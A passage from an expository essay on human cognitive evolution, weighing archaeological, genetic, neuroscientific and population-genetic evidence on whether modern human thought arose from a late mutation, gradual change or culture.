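Klein also relied on food remains from the South African coast. At Klasies River, people living there more than 60,000 years ago hunted docile eland more than dangerous buffalo and wild pigs, and left few fish bones. Later people in the region fished regularly and killed more of the dangerous animals. The tortoises and limpets at the older sites are larger, which suggests that fewer people were collecting them.

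Skulls can't show whether the proposed mutation happened. The braincase gradually became rounder between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. The gene FOXP2 was a candidate for a time, because damage to it causes a severe speech disorder and the human version differs slightly from the chimpanzee one. But researchers later found the human version in Neanderthal DNA too, as American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* recounts. That version therefore probably arose before the two lineages separated, more than half a million years ago. Another mutation could have done what Klein proposed, but nobody has identified one with the right date and effect.

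### Older finds in Africa

McBrearty and Brooks argued that modern human behaviour seemed to appear suddenly because archaeologists knew Europe much better than Africa. *Homo sapiens* arrived in Europe late and brought many habits with them. In Africa, the same habits appeared one at a time, at sites far apart, starting with the Middle Stone Age toolkits of 250,000 to 300,000 years ago. Archaeologists have made many of the most persuasive finds since McBrearty and Brooks published their argument.

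| Site | Date (years ago) | Find |
|---|---|---|
| Olorgesailie, Kenya | About 300,000 | Pigments, and obsidian carried at least 25 km |
| Pinnacle Point, South Africa | 164,000 | Shellfish remains, ground pigment and small blades |
| Bizmoune Cave, Morocco | At least 142,000 | Pierced shell beads |
| Blombos Cave, South Africa | 100,000 | Kits for making ochre paint, kept in shells |
| Katanda, Democratic Republic of the Congo | About 90,000 (disputed) | Barbed bone points for fishing |
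| Blombos Cave, South Africa | 77,000–73,000 | Engraved ochre, and a drawing in ochre crayon |
| Sibudu, South Africa | About 64,000 | Small stone points, probably arrowheads |
| Diepkloof, South Africa | About 60,000 | Engraved ostrich eggshell containers |

Supporters of the late date replied that isolated objects prove little, because natural scratches can look like engravings and younger objects can sink into older layers. For claims about evidence more than 50,000 years old, the passages in the MIT OpenCourseWare handout require fairly large numbers of highly patterned objects from deep, sealed deposits. Diepkloof comes close to meeting this standard, with more than 250 engraved fragments that repeat a few geometric designs. This is strong evidence that some people had conventional designs before 50,000 years ago.

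Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reject the idea that modern behaviours appeared suddenly as a package, but they also doubt that these behaviours built up steadily across the whole of Africa. In their account, innovations appeared in different regions at different times, lasted for varying periods and often vanished. They find no direct link between these innovations and a change in the brain.

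Klein's position still has some support, because beads and engravings appear and disappear before 50,000 years ago and become widespread and persistent afterwards. But the people who made engraved containers at Diepkloof already had the mental ability the work requires. A later mutation could explain at most why more people did such things, and there are other possible explanations for that.

### The newest dates for cave art

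Many cave paintings contain no carbon that can be dated, so archaeologists date the mineral crusts that formed over them. Water seeping down a cave wall deposits calcite containing a little uranium but almost no thorium. The uranium decays into thorium at a known rate, so the ratio of the two gives the age of the crust, and the painting underneath must be older.

In 2024, archaeologists used this method at Leang Karampuang, a cave on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, and found that a painting of a pig with three human-like figures was at least 51,200 years old. In January 2026, an Indonesian and Australian team reported a minimum age of 67,800 years for a hand stencil at Liang Metanduno, on the nearby island of Muna. The animal drawings at Chauvet in France are only about 36,000 years old.

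If *Homo sapiens* made the Muna hand stencil, people had taken the habit of marking cave walls as far as Indonesia at least 17,000 years before Klein's mutation. But no skeleton identifies the artist, and other hominins lived in the region. A defender of the late date could also argue that a stencil takes less imagination than a picture of an animal, and that the oldest known animal picture is close to Klein's date. That argument is weak, because the picture's age of 51,200 years is only a minimum and the habit must have started before the oldest surviving example.

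Some Spanish cave art has minimum ages of about 65,000 years, when only Neanderthals are known to have lived there. Critics object that water may have washed uranium out of the mineral crusts used to date the art, making them appear too old. Neanderthals also seem to have used pigments and shells symbolically at Cueva de los Aviones in Spain more than 115,000 years ago. According to Peaceful Science's *When Did We Become Human?*, the researchers who dated that site inferred that Neanderthals and modern humans inherited a capacity for symbolism from a common ancestor. The inference is reasonable if the dates are correct, though two closely related species could have developed symbolic behaviour separately.

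### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Art is too rare to trace across millions of years, but stone tools survive almost everywhere that hominins lived. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) used these tools to look for the beginning of cumulative culture.

They divided toolmaking into "procedural units", distinct actions such as striking with a hard stone, rotating the core (the block that flakes come from), grinding its edge or heating the stone so that it flakes more easily. *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige 2022), the doctoral thesis that preceded the paper, lists 33 of these units. The researchers recorded which units appeared in published descriptions of 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites.

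The researchers needed a baseline for how many steps are possible without cumulative culture. Part of it came from other primates. In the thesis, chimpanz
ees' nut-cracking with a hammer and anvil counts as two steps. Termite fishing with brush-tipped stems, by chimpanzees in the Republic of Congo, counts as six, with five to make the probe and one to restore its tip. Another part came from experiments in which people struck flakes from randomly chosen places on a core, with no design in mind. Some results still looked like handaxes or carefully prepared cores, and the longest sequence had five steps. The published paper also used experiments with inexperienced human toolmakers. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the combined baseline as one to six steps.

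| Period (years ago) | Steps per sequence | Compared with the baseline of 1–6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3–1.8 million | 2–4 | Within it |
| 1.8 million–600,000 | 4–7 | Overlaps and slightly exceeds it |
| After 600,000 | 5–18 | Reaches three times its maximum |

Paige and Perreault concluded that by about 600,000 years ago some techniques were too complex to exist without cumulative culture. According to ASU News, hearths, wooden structures and stone blades fixed to handles also appear in this broad period. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives a similar range, roughly 750,000 to 125,000 years ago, because experiments with living people suggest that the more difficult tools of that time are very hard to learn just by watching.

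The date when hominins began to rely on cumulative culture depends on how many toolmaking steps researchers require as evidence. In his thesis, Paige used 56 sequences and concluded that hominins already relied on it about two million years ago. One reason was that toolmaking at a Ugandan site, about 1.8 million years old, took seven steps, one more than the termite probe. The 2024 paper treats such a small excess as inconclusive. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* supports that caution, arguing that individuals could in principle have worked out early toolmaking techniques for themselves.

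The counts are also rough. Paige recorded every technique reported for a site, even when the techniques belonged to separate procedures, so a high score can reflect a varied toolkit instead of one long procedure. His thesis had only 12 sites older than about 770,000 years and 44 younger ones, so rare, complex tools were more likely to turn up in the younger group. When he corrected for this in a simulation, the date at which toolmaking began to change faster became much less certain. *Complexity and technological evolution* finds that no existing dataset is adequate to test whether technology in general grows more complex.

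Even so, the results fit poorly with a leap 50,000 years ago. In the thesis, Neanderthals and their probable ancestors used 9 to 13 steps, with a median of 10.5, and *Homo sapiens* before farming used 7 to 15, with a median of 10. The comparison could miss a modest difference because it includes only 6 sequences from the first group and 11 from the second. In a larger sample, Paige counted types of tools and cores instead and found a median of 6.5 for Neanderthals and their relatives and 8 for *Homo sapiens*. He calls that difference insignificant, although his reported p-value of 0.02 is below the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

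The number of steps rose rapidly after 600,000 years ago compared with the previous 2.7 million years, but the rise began long before Klein's date. In the thesis, the longest sequence had reached nine steps by about 500,000 years ago and 15 before farming began.

### Dating language from population splits

Language leaves no fossils, so Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025) tried to date it from genetics in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population 135 thousand years ago*. Every living population has language, and all languages have similar basic structures. The earliest known split among living populations separated the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa from those of everyone else. If the capacity for language had evolved in only one group after the split, the other group should lack it or communicate in a fundamentally different way. Neither is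 true, so the capacity must be older than the split.

To date the split, the researchers collected 15 genetic studies published between 2007 and 2023:

- Nine studies of whole genomes gave a median of 136,000 years, plus or minus 23,000.
- Three studies of the Y chromosome, which passes from father to son, gave 138,000, plus or minus 18,000.
- Three studies of mitochondrial DNA, which passes through mothers, gave 110,000, plus or minus 30,000.

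They estimated that the capacity existed by about 135,000 years ago at the latest, plus or minus 20,000 years. If they are right, Klein's mutation came far too late to have created it.

Interbreeding is the main difficulty. Populations can keep exchanging genes after they split, so a useful variant can spread from one to the other long afterwards. A trait that everyone now has could therefore be younger than the first split. This makes a date after 135,000 years ago possible, but Klein's date of 50,000 years ago is much less plausible, because the variant would have had to reach every population in Africa and also the ancestors of Aboriginal Australians, who had left Africa by about then.

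The date of the split is also less certain than the medians suggest. The upper limits in the individual studies range from 110,000 to 210,000 years ago, and the lower limits from 53,000 to 178,000. Miyagawa and colleagues cite further work that puts the split before 160,000 years ago. The older the split, the stronger the case against a late mutation.

A capacity can also exist long before anyone uses it, as the capacity for writing did. Unlike writing, language is found in even the most isolated societies, so it is much less likely to have been a late invention that spread by contact. Miyagawa and colleagues themselves discuss a proposal that language was first used only for private thought and later became a means of communication.

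The argument doesn't give an earliest date for language. Neanderthals may have had language too, in which case it could be more than half a million years old. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* describes brain scans in which making handaxes activates regions strongly linked to language. This is consistent with toolmaking and language evolving together, but overlapping brain activity can't show that early toolmakers talked.

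Miyagawa and colleagues also suggest that language triggered the spread of symbolic behaviour about 100,000 years ago. The evidence for this is much weaker, because their own dates put the supposed trigger 35,000 years before its effect. They accept that language may instead have sped up changes already under way.

### Preservation and population size

Some of the apparent leap may be due to which objects survive. Stibbard-Hawkes studied the belongings of three modern African foraging groups, whose members have modern minds, and found that they would leave little lasting evidence of symbolic behaviour. Most of their objects are made of materials that rot, and the parts most likely to survive belong to practical tools. The archaeologist Steven Mithen had argued that people who made tattoos, ice carvings or sand paintings would probably also have made art in bone and stone. The modern groups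 show that this assumption is unsafe. Older sites have also had longer to erode, so a habit that was equally common throughout would still seem to become more common towards the present.

Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009) argued that a real leap could also happen without any change in the brain. They started from a model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in which each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, and a larger group has more chances of producing an improvement. The average change in skill per generation is

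Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Here N is the number of learners, α is the typical loss in copying, and β measures how much the results vary. If α is seven times β, skill declines in groups of fewer than about 620 learners and improves in larger ones. A group that grows from 300 to 1,200 learners goes from steadily losing skill to steadily gaining it, even though each person learns as well as before.

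Powell and colleagues simulated many small groups linked by migration and found that denser or better-connected populations could sustain more complex skills. They estimated from genetic data that Europe's population density about 45,000 years ago, at the start of its supposed revolution, was similar to that of sub-Saharan Africa about 90,000 years ago, when modern behaviour first appeared there. The model can also explain why beads and engravings disappeared from some regions, because a shrinking or isolated population loses skills. *The origins of human cumulative culture* also stresses contact between populations, which let people combine innovations from different places.

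In 2016, Vaesen and colleagues challenged both the model's assumptions and the evidence for it. They argued that people in traditional societies often learn from their parents, not from the best expert available, and that this greatly reduces the advantage of a large group. Among recent hunter-gatherers, toolkit size doesn't consistently follow population size, and in several comparisons environmental risk predicts it better. Genetic methods estimate the number of people who contributed to later generations, which can differ greatly from the number who could learn from one another.

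The result also depends on how complexity is defined. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* defines it by how strongly the parts of a technique depend on one another, rather than by their number. In late handaxe making, for example, a good strike depends on first preparing the edge, which has steps of its own. With this definition, population size matters much less in the model. Experiments show that larger groups are better at keeping a complex technique, but *Complexity and technological evolution* points out that these experiments don't test whether larger groups make techniques more complex.

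Changes in behaviour could also have caused the population growth. Klein took the smaller tortoises and limpets at later South African sites as evidence of a growing population, but he thought it grew because people had become better at finding food. To decide between the two accounts, archaeologists would need to know whether behaviour or population size changed first, and neither the genetic estimates nor the dates of most sites are precise enough to establish that.

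## How much had to change between an ape and a human?

The brain of the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees may have needed only a few changes to become a human brain, or it may have needed thousands. If a few were enough, small changes to an ape's brain can make it far more capable, and the last stage of human evolution was short because little had to change. If it took thousands, selection must have worked on many of them at once, and the length of that stage is a poor measure of how much changed.

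### An enlarged primate brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei. She stains the nuclei, counts the neurons in a small sample and scales the count up to the whole brain. By her count, a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. *Econeurobiology and brain development in children* gives about 30 billion for a gorilla.

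In rodents, species with more neurons also have larger ones, so brain mass increases faster than the number of neurons. In primates, neurons stay about the same size, and a brain with twice as many weighs about twice as much. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues conclude in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* that the human brain fits every such rule they have found for primates. It has the mass, the volumes of grey and white matter, and the ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons elsewhere that would be expected of a primate brain with that many neurons, and only the number of neurons is exceptional. They suggest that human ancestors overcame a shortage of food energy that still limits other apes.

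The figures for apes are less direct than the human one. In gorillas and orangutans, Herculano-Houzel counted cells only in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement, and used the primate rules to calculate the rest. The calculated brain sizes matched the measured ones, which supports the rules, but she could have missed a difference confined to the cortex.

Having many neurons isn't enough to produce human intelligence. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, which leaves about six billion for the rest of the brain. The human cortex alone has about 16 billion.

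The genetic changes behind a larger brain could have been simple. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the enlargement mainly to timing. The brains of primate fetuses grow quickly, and human brains keep growing at this rate into early infancy. This may have required changes in the activity of only a few regulatory genes. According to the same paper, the human brain has changed less from that of early mammals than the brain of the aye-aye, a nocturnal lemur from Madagascar, has.

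### Changes in wiring

The anthropologist Ralph Holloway thinks that reorganisation of the brain mattered at least as much as its growth. *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution*, a 2005 article that reports his view, also describes large spindle-shaped neurons. At the time, researchers had found these cells only in apes and humans, and thought they might help people make quick social judgements. Researchers have since found them in other mammals.

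Other claims of this kind have had similar problems. Lancaster (2024), in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, reports no type of neuron shown to be unique to humans. The "rosehip" neuron is still a candidate, because researchers have compared humans only with mice. The human cortex has the same layers and proportions of cell types as the cortex of other great apes, and even the language areas have counterparts in other primates.

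The differences Lancaster does find are mostly in quantity. The human cortex has about twice as many neurons as another great ape's, an increase of roughly eight billion. Its neurons also have longer and more branched dendrites, the fibres that receive signals. Each neuron has about four times as many spines, the small bumps on dendrites where many of the signals arrive. That implies about eight times as many connections on spines, in a cortex only about three times as large. The factor of eight is rough, because researchers have examined spines in only some areas of the cortex, but it suggests that volume understates how much the brains differ.

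Andrew Barron, Marta Halina and Colin Klein think the change was more fundamental. Science in Public's *Five steps to a world of intelligent life* summarises their theory that brains have evolved through five computational designs, starting with the diffuse nerve net of a jellyfish. Monkeys, rats and birds have the fourth design, in which several feedback systems exchange information. Humans have the fifth, a "reflective" brain that can change how information flows within it to suit the task.

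This theory is compatible with ordinary primate anatomy, because a small change in wiring could greatly affect how a brain processes information. For the same reason, we can't infer from it how many genetic changes the fifth design required.

### Genes that only humans have

Lancaster counts more than 35 million single-letter differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. About half of these arose on the chimpanzee side, and most have little or no effect. Thousands of short sequences that had hardly changed in other animals changed in humans, and many of them seem to regulate genes. When researchers tested human and chimpanzee versions of such sequences in cells, the two versions differed in activity in 30–60% of cases, but Lancaster thinks very few matter much for the brain.

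Some of the best-studied candidates are extra genes. A stretch of DNA is sometimes duplicated by mistake, and the spare copy can change while the original keeps working. *Evolution and cell-type specificity of human-specific genes preferentially expressed in progenitors* identifies 15 human-specific genes that are active in progenitors, the dividing cells that produce the neurons of the cortex.

One of the 15, ARHGAP11B, arose about five million years ago as an incomplete copy of another gene. According to Heide and Huttner (2021), in *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly*, the copy at first had no effect on progenitors. Later, a single letter changed from C to G, which caused cells to cut 55 letters out of the gene's message and gave the protein a new ending. Only this version increases the number of basal progenitors, which can divide repeatedly and so produce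 many neurons.

The NOTCH2NL family consists of three partial copies of NOTCH2, a gene that helps determine when progenitors stop dividing and become neurons. The preprint *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* (Real, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) reports that chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas also have partial copies, largely from separate duplications. Only the human copies appear to produce a stable protein, probably because they lost four DNA letters near the end of the gene. The researchers estimate that the human copies began to form about 4.5 million years ago and diversified between 2.8 and 1.6 million years ago. This is close to when hominin brains began to grow, but each estimate could be wrong by up to about a million years.

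Researchers have tested these genes by adding them to other animals. *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex* (Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues, 2018) used ferrets because their brains, unlike mouse brains, are naturally folded. Experiments on developing chimpanzee brains would be unethical, so *Human-specific ARHGAP11B ensures human-like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* (Fischer, Fernández Ortuño and colleagues, 2022) used organoids, pieces of brain tissue a few millimetres across grown from stem cells.

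| Gene | Animal or tissue | Change | Effect | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARHGAP11B | Mouse embryos | Added | More basal progenitors; the normally smooth cortex folded in half the cases | Heide and Huttner |
| ARHGAP11B | Ferret embryos | Added | More basal progenitors and more neurons in the upper layers | Kalebic and colleagues |
| ARHGAP11B | Marmoset fetuses | Added | Larger, folded cortex | Heide and Huttner |
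| ARHGAP11B | Adult mice | Added before birth | Larger cortex and better cognitive performance | Fischer and colleagues |
| ARHGAP11B | Chimpanzee organoids | Added | Twice the share of basal progenitors | Fischer and colleagues |
| ARHGAP11B | Human organoids | Blocked | Basal progenitors fell to the chimpanzee level | Fischer and colleagues |
| NOTCH2NLA | Mouse embryos | Added | More basal progenitors | Heide and Huttner |
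| NOTCH2NLB | Mouse embryos | Added | More of the earlier progenitors, no change in basal ones | Heide and Huttner |
| NOTCH2NLA and B | Mouse organoids | Added | No obvious difference in the tissue | Heide and Huttner |
| NOTCH2NL family | Human organoids | Most copies deleted | Smaller organoids | Heide and Huttner |

The evidence for ARHGAP11B is the stronger of the two, because adding it and blocking it have opposite effects. The marmoset experiment is especially useful because the gene was controlled by its own human sequence and active at roughly natural levels, while in most of the other experiments researchers forced cells to make unusually large amounts of the protein. Fischer and colleagues used one human and one chimpanzee cell line for most of their work, so some of the measured species difference could be a difference between two individuals.

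Some evidence that NOTCH2NL genes affect brain size comes from patients. Heide and Huttner describe nine people with abnormally small heads and a deletion on chromosome 1, all of whom lacked a copy of NOTCH2NLA, NOTCH2NLB or both. But the deletion also removes neighbouring genes, and losing those could be the cause.

*What Are the Human-Specific Aspects of Neocortex Development?* counts slightly fewer than 100 protein changes that nearly all living people share and that Neanderthals and their relatives lacked. One is in the gene NOVA1. *Unraveling Human Brain Development and Evolution Using Organoid Models* describes a prominent experiment in which researchers put the older version of NOVA1 into human stem cells. The resulting organoids were smaller and rougher, and 277 genes differed in activity, but this result has failed to replicate.

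In *Efficient high-precision homology-directed repair-dependent genome editing by HDRobust*, another team made the same edit by a more precise method and found that the older version had no effect on the organoids' size or shape. With the original method, 69% of the cell lines had an abnormal number of copies of the gene, compared with 3% with the new one. Accidental damage may therefore have caused the original result, though the two teams' organoids could also have differed in other ways.

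The experiments make it plausible that a few mutations caused much of the increase in neurons. They provide much less evidence about intelligence, because only the tests on mice measured anything beyond cells and tissue. Other genes may have affected how neurons connect. SRGAP2C, for example, slows the maturation of connections between neurons and makes those connections denser. *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys* dates the gene to about 2.4 million years ago.

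### Apes and children on the same tests

If the genetic differences were few, they might have improved one kind of ability far more than others. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tasks involved finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using tools. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating and working out what someone intended.

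On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged about 68% correct, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children averaged 74% and the two ape species between 33% and 36%. In one task, an experimenter showed how to open a plastic tube with a reward inside. The children generally copied the method, while the apes tended to smash the tube or pull at the contents with their teeth.

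Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, and that these skills help children acquire the rest of their culture's knowledge. On this view, a fairly narrow change could have produced a very wide gap between adult apes and adult humans by making cumulative culture possible.

De Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, objected that the comparison was unfair because the experimenters were human, so the children were dealing with their own species and the apes were not. This would most affect the social tasks, where the difference appeared. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but it makes its size uncertain.

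The equal scores on the physical tasks are also hard to interpret. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to baboons and macaques and found that they did about as well as the great apes on most of them. Either monkeys and apes are equally intelligent, or the tasks are too crude to detect some differences, in which case they may also have missed differences between children and chimpanzees. Two-year-olds are also still a long way from adult ability, so the test can't show how much of the later gap comes from culture and how much from continued brain development.

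### How fast a useful mutation spreads

Population genetics can put a limit on how many changes evolution could have made one after another. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) uses two standard formulas for this. The first gives the chance that a new gene variant reaches fixation, the point at which every member of the population has it. If the variant's bearers leave on average 1 + s times as many offspring as others do, where s is the selection coefficient, the chance of fixation is only about 2s. The chance is this low because most new variants, even useful ones, disappear while they are still rare. Their few bearers may die young or have children who don't inherit the variant.

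To see where 2s comes from, let π be the chance that the descendants of a single copy survive. If each copy leaves a random number of copies, with an average of 1 + s, the chance that they all eventually die out is

1 − π = e^(−(1 + s)π).

When s is small, the solution is π ≈ 2s.

The second formula gives the time a successful variant takes to spread. The variant's frequency p rises by about sp(1 − p) per generation, which is slow when few of the population have it, fastest when half do, and slow again when almost all do. Spreading through a population of N individuals takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations.

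Yudkowsky's example is a variant with an advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000. It has a 6% chance of fixation and needs 2 × 13.1/0.03, or about 875 generations. At 25 years to a generation, that is about 22,000 years. The 6.5 million years since the human–chimpanzee split contain about 260,000 generations, enough for roughly 300 such changes in strict succession. The number depends heavily on the advantage:

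| Advantage (s) | Chance of fixation | Generations to spread | Years to spread | Changes in succession since the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 26,000 | 656,000 | 10 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,600 | 66,000 | 100 |
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 | 300 |
| 10% | About 20% | 260 | 6,600 | 1,000 |

Many more changes can spread at the same time if each is useful by itself, since sexual reproduction brings together variants that arose in different individuals. But changes that depend on one another have to spread one after another. Suppose variant B gives a 3% advantage only to individuals who also have variant A. While 1% of the population has A, only about one in a hundred carriers of B benefits, so B's average advantage is 0.03% and its chance of fixation is 0.06% instead of 6%. A variant that needs both A and B has little advantage until both are common.

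Some human-specific genetic changes depend on others or work together with them. The single-letter change in ARHGAP11B could have its effect only after a duplication had produced a spare copy of the gene. *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance* describes two genes that work as a pair. NOTCH2NLB enlarges the stock of early progenitors, and NBPF14 helps turn some of their offspring into basal progenitors.

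The figure of 300 is rough and could be too low, because B can start to spread once A is common. A reaches half the population about halfway through the 875 generations, so there might be 600 changes if they overlap.

It could also be much too high, because the formula leaves out the wait for each mutation to occur. Each copy of a given letter of human DNA mutates about once in 80 million births, and genetic estimates suggest that our ancestors' breeding population was often nearer 10,000 than 500,000. In a population that small, a change to one particular letter that gave a 3% advantage would take about 67,000 generations on average to occur and escape early loss. Only about four such specific changes would fit into the time since the split. Usually many different mutations can have much the same effect, and if a thousand would serve equally well, the wait falls to 67 generations.

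A long chain of precise, interdependent changes is therefore unlikely to have produced the human brain. There was time for many independent adjustments and some short chains. That is consistent with the human brain having more neurons and connections than an ape's but otherwise being built in much the same way.

### Did each improvement become harder?

Yudkowsky concludes that the evolutionary record shows no sign of selection yielding diminishing returns in intelligence. If returns had diminished, each improvement to an already capable brain would have required more selection than the one before.

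His simplest evidence is the pace of change. If returns had diminished sharply, getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and it did not. He thinks brain size rose steadily or accelerated somewhat. Fossil skulls broadly support this, despite the dispute over pauses, but they are evidence only of brain volume. His evidence about intelligence itself is much weaker, because it is a general impression drawn from tools, campfires and throat anatomy.

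A better argument starts from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with fewer neurons. If extra thinking brings little benefit, selection should favour a smaller brain that saves the energy. Hominin brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used over most of that period. Yudkowsky compares this to cheaper lighting, which can lead people to use so much more light that they spend more on it in total. He accepts that the argument shows only that the returns stayed high enough to justify the energy used by a larger brain, and gives no figure for them.

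He also argues that with diminishing returns, other species should have nearly caught up. Chimpanzees, for example, should have had time to develop a simple protolanguage while hominins slowly evolved full grammar. But that would follow only if selection had favoured language in chimpanzees too, and there is no reason to assume that it did. Several hominins with large brains, including Neanderthals, did come close and then died out. Their extinction partly explains the gap between humans and the next most intelligent living species.

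The most serious objection is that selection on the brain may have intensified. Once hominins depended on tools, cooperation and planning, differences in intelligence would have had a greater effect on who survived and had children. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that selection on brains became a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus* appeared. The last 1.8 million years might then contain as much selection on brains as all the time since the first animals. If so, progress that looks steady over time would mean that the same amount of selection was producing much less improvement than it had earlier.

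He accepts that selection probably intensified, perhaps greatly, but gives two reasons why this doesn't save the case for diminishing returns. First, stronger selection spreads each variant faster and acts on more variants at once, but interdependent changes still have to come in order. This would explain why even intense selection left a brain so similar to a chimpanzee's. Second, a variant with a very small advantage will probably disappear, and will spread very slowly if it survives. Even under intense selection, evolution couldn't have moved quickly if each new variant was nearly useless, so the variants that did spread must have been of real benefit. If there was a great deal of selection, he argues, there must also have been a great deal of improvement, and humans must be much more intelligent than chimpanzees.

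This reply works against the extreme case, in which improvements had come to give their bearers almost no benefit, but it is less effective against a moderate decline in that benefit. The minimum advantage applies to new mutations that spread one at a time. Selection can also enlarge a brain by making many existing variants slightly more common, even if each has a tiny effect and none reaches fixation.

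The formulas also measure reproductive success, not intelligence. Yudkowsky recognises that if hominins preferred the cleverest available mates, a small difference in intelligence could have made a disproportionate difference to reproductive success. Cumulative culture could have had the same effect more generally. A hominin who learned slightly better than others would have gained little when the most complex tool took four steps to make, but much more when it took fifteen. A smaller improvement in the brain could then have spread as fast as a larger one had a million years earlier, even if improvements of any given size had become harder to find.

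## Did the step from early humans to exceptional individuals need more evolution?

Stone Age foragers and Albert Einstein belonged to the same species, but nobody did theoretical physics 50,000 years ago. Selection may have kept improving the brain after *Homo sapiens* appeared. Chance may also matter, because parents sometimes pass on a rare combination of ordinary gene variants that makes their child exceptional. Einstein also built on several thousand years of other people's mathematics and physics.

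Suppose a couple today could adopt a forager's baby from 50,000 years ago. If the gap between people then and now came from new genetic change, the child would probably struggle at school. If it came from culture, the child would do about as well as its classmates. If rare combinations matter most, a few of the babies born in that period would have grown up to be as exceptional as Einstein. Nobody can run this experiment, but we can use ancient DNA, some arithmetic and a century of test scores to help predict the result.

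### Selection since the Stone Age

In *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution*, Hawks, Wang and colleagues (2007) argued that human evolution sped up greatly in the last 40,000 years. They searched 3.9 million variable positions in the DNA of people with northern European, West African and East Asian ancestry for variants that had spread quickly. A new variant arises on one stretch of chromosome, which is broken into smaller pieces over the generations as chromosomes exchange segments. If a variant is common but the stretch around it is still long, it probably spread quickly because it helped its bearers. In *Our new paper on why human evolution accelerated*, Hawks counts more than 3,000 such variants in the West African sample, 2,800 in the European and 2,300 in the East Asian.

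The researchers then compared the recent rate, about one new selected variant every two years, with the long-term one. Humans and chimpanzees have evolved separately for about six million years each, so at the recent rate they should differ by about six million useful changes. Their proteins differ at only about 40,000 positions, and Hawks thinks selection caused perhaps a third of those. Even after allowing for useful changes outside proteins, he put the recent rate at about 100 times the long-term one. Mattmiller (2007), in a University of Wisconsin news release, applies that figure to the past 5,000 years. Hawks attributes the faster rate to growing populations, which produced more mutations, and to farming, towns and new diseases, which made more of them useful. Many of the selected genes affect diet or resistance to infection.

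Ancient DNA allows a more direct test, because geneticists can see how common a variant was at different dates. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026; preprint 2024) used DNA from 15,836 ancient people who lived in Europe and neighbouring regions over the last 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people. The data for 10,016 of the ancient people were new.

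Migration is the main difficulty in such a study. If farmers with a certain variant move into a region, the variant becomes more common there even if it does nobody any good. For each of 9.7 million variants, the researchers therefore fitted the model

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + st + g.

Here p is the variant's frequency in the population a person came from, α is a constant and t is the date when the person lived. The term g accounts for what the person's genetic similarity to the rest of the sample would predict, including the effects of migration. If the date still helps to predict the frequency once g is included, the selection coefficient s is not zero.

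The researchers found 479 places in the genome that they judged more than 99% likely to have been under selection. No earlier study of ancient DNA had found more than 21. The median selection coefficient was 0.86%, which in this model would raise a variant's frequency from 10% to about 33% in 10,000 years. They also projected that at least 3,800 variants had been under selection, although they attribute only about 2% of all the changes in frequency to selection. Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, notes that 3,800 would correspond to about a sixth of human genes, close to his team's 2007 estimate of a seventh.

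The projection is less secure than the 479. The geneticist Graham Coop told Zimmer (2026), who covered the study for the *New York Times*, that many of the weaker cases might have nothing to do with selection. Sasha Gusev, another geneticist, had doubts about the statistical methods in general.

The findings also don't prove a hundredfold acceleration. Hawks and colleagues assumed that most variants now spreading would eventually reach everyone, but some spread and then become rarer. One variant of the immune gene TYK2, which greatly raises the risk of tuberculosis, rose from almost nothing to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago and has since fallen to about 3%. If such reversals were always common, selection could have acted just as often in the Stone Age and left few lasting differences. Akbari and colleagues consider both this possibility and a real increase in selection, and they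 have some direct evidence of an increase for traits related to immunity and metabolism.

In either case, no recent mutation can have been essential for modern thought. Europeans and East Asians share ancestors who lived 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. In *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the geneticist David Reich, whose laboratory produced the ancient-DNA study, says that almost no variant is universal in one of these populations and absent from the other. People from both learn physics equally well. As with language, any gene variant needed to learn physics must therefore be older than the split, or have spread to both populations since. Recent selection could at most have shifted the average by making helpful variants more common.

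### Variants associated with test scores

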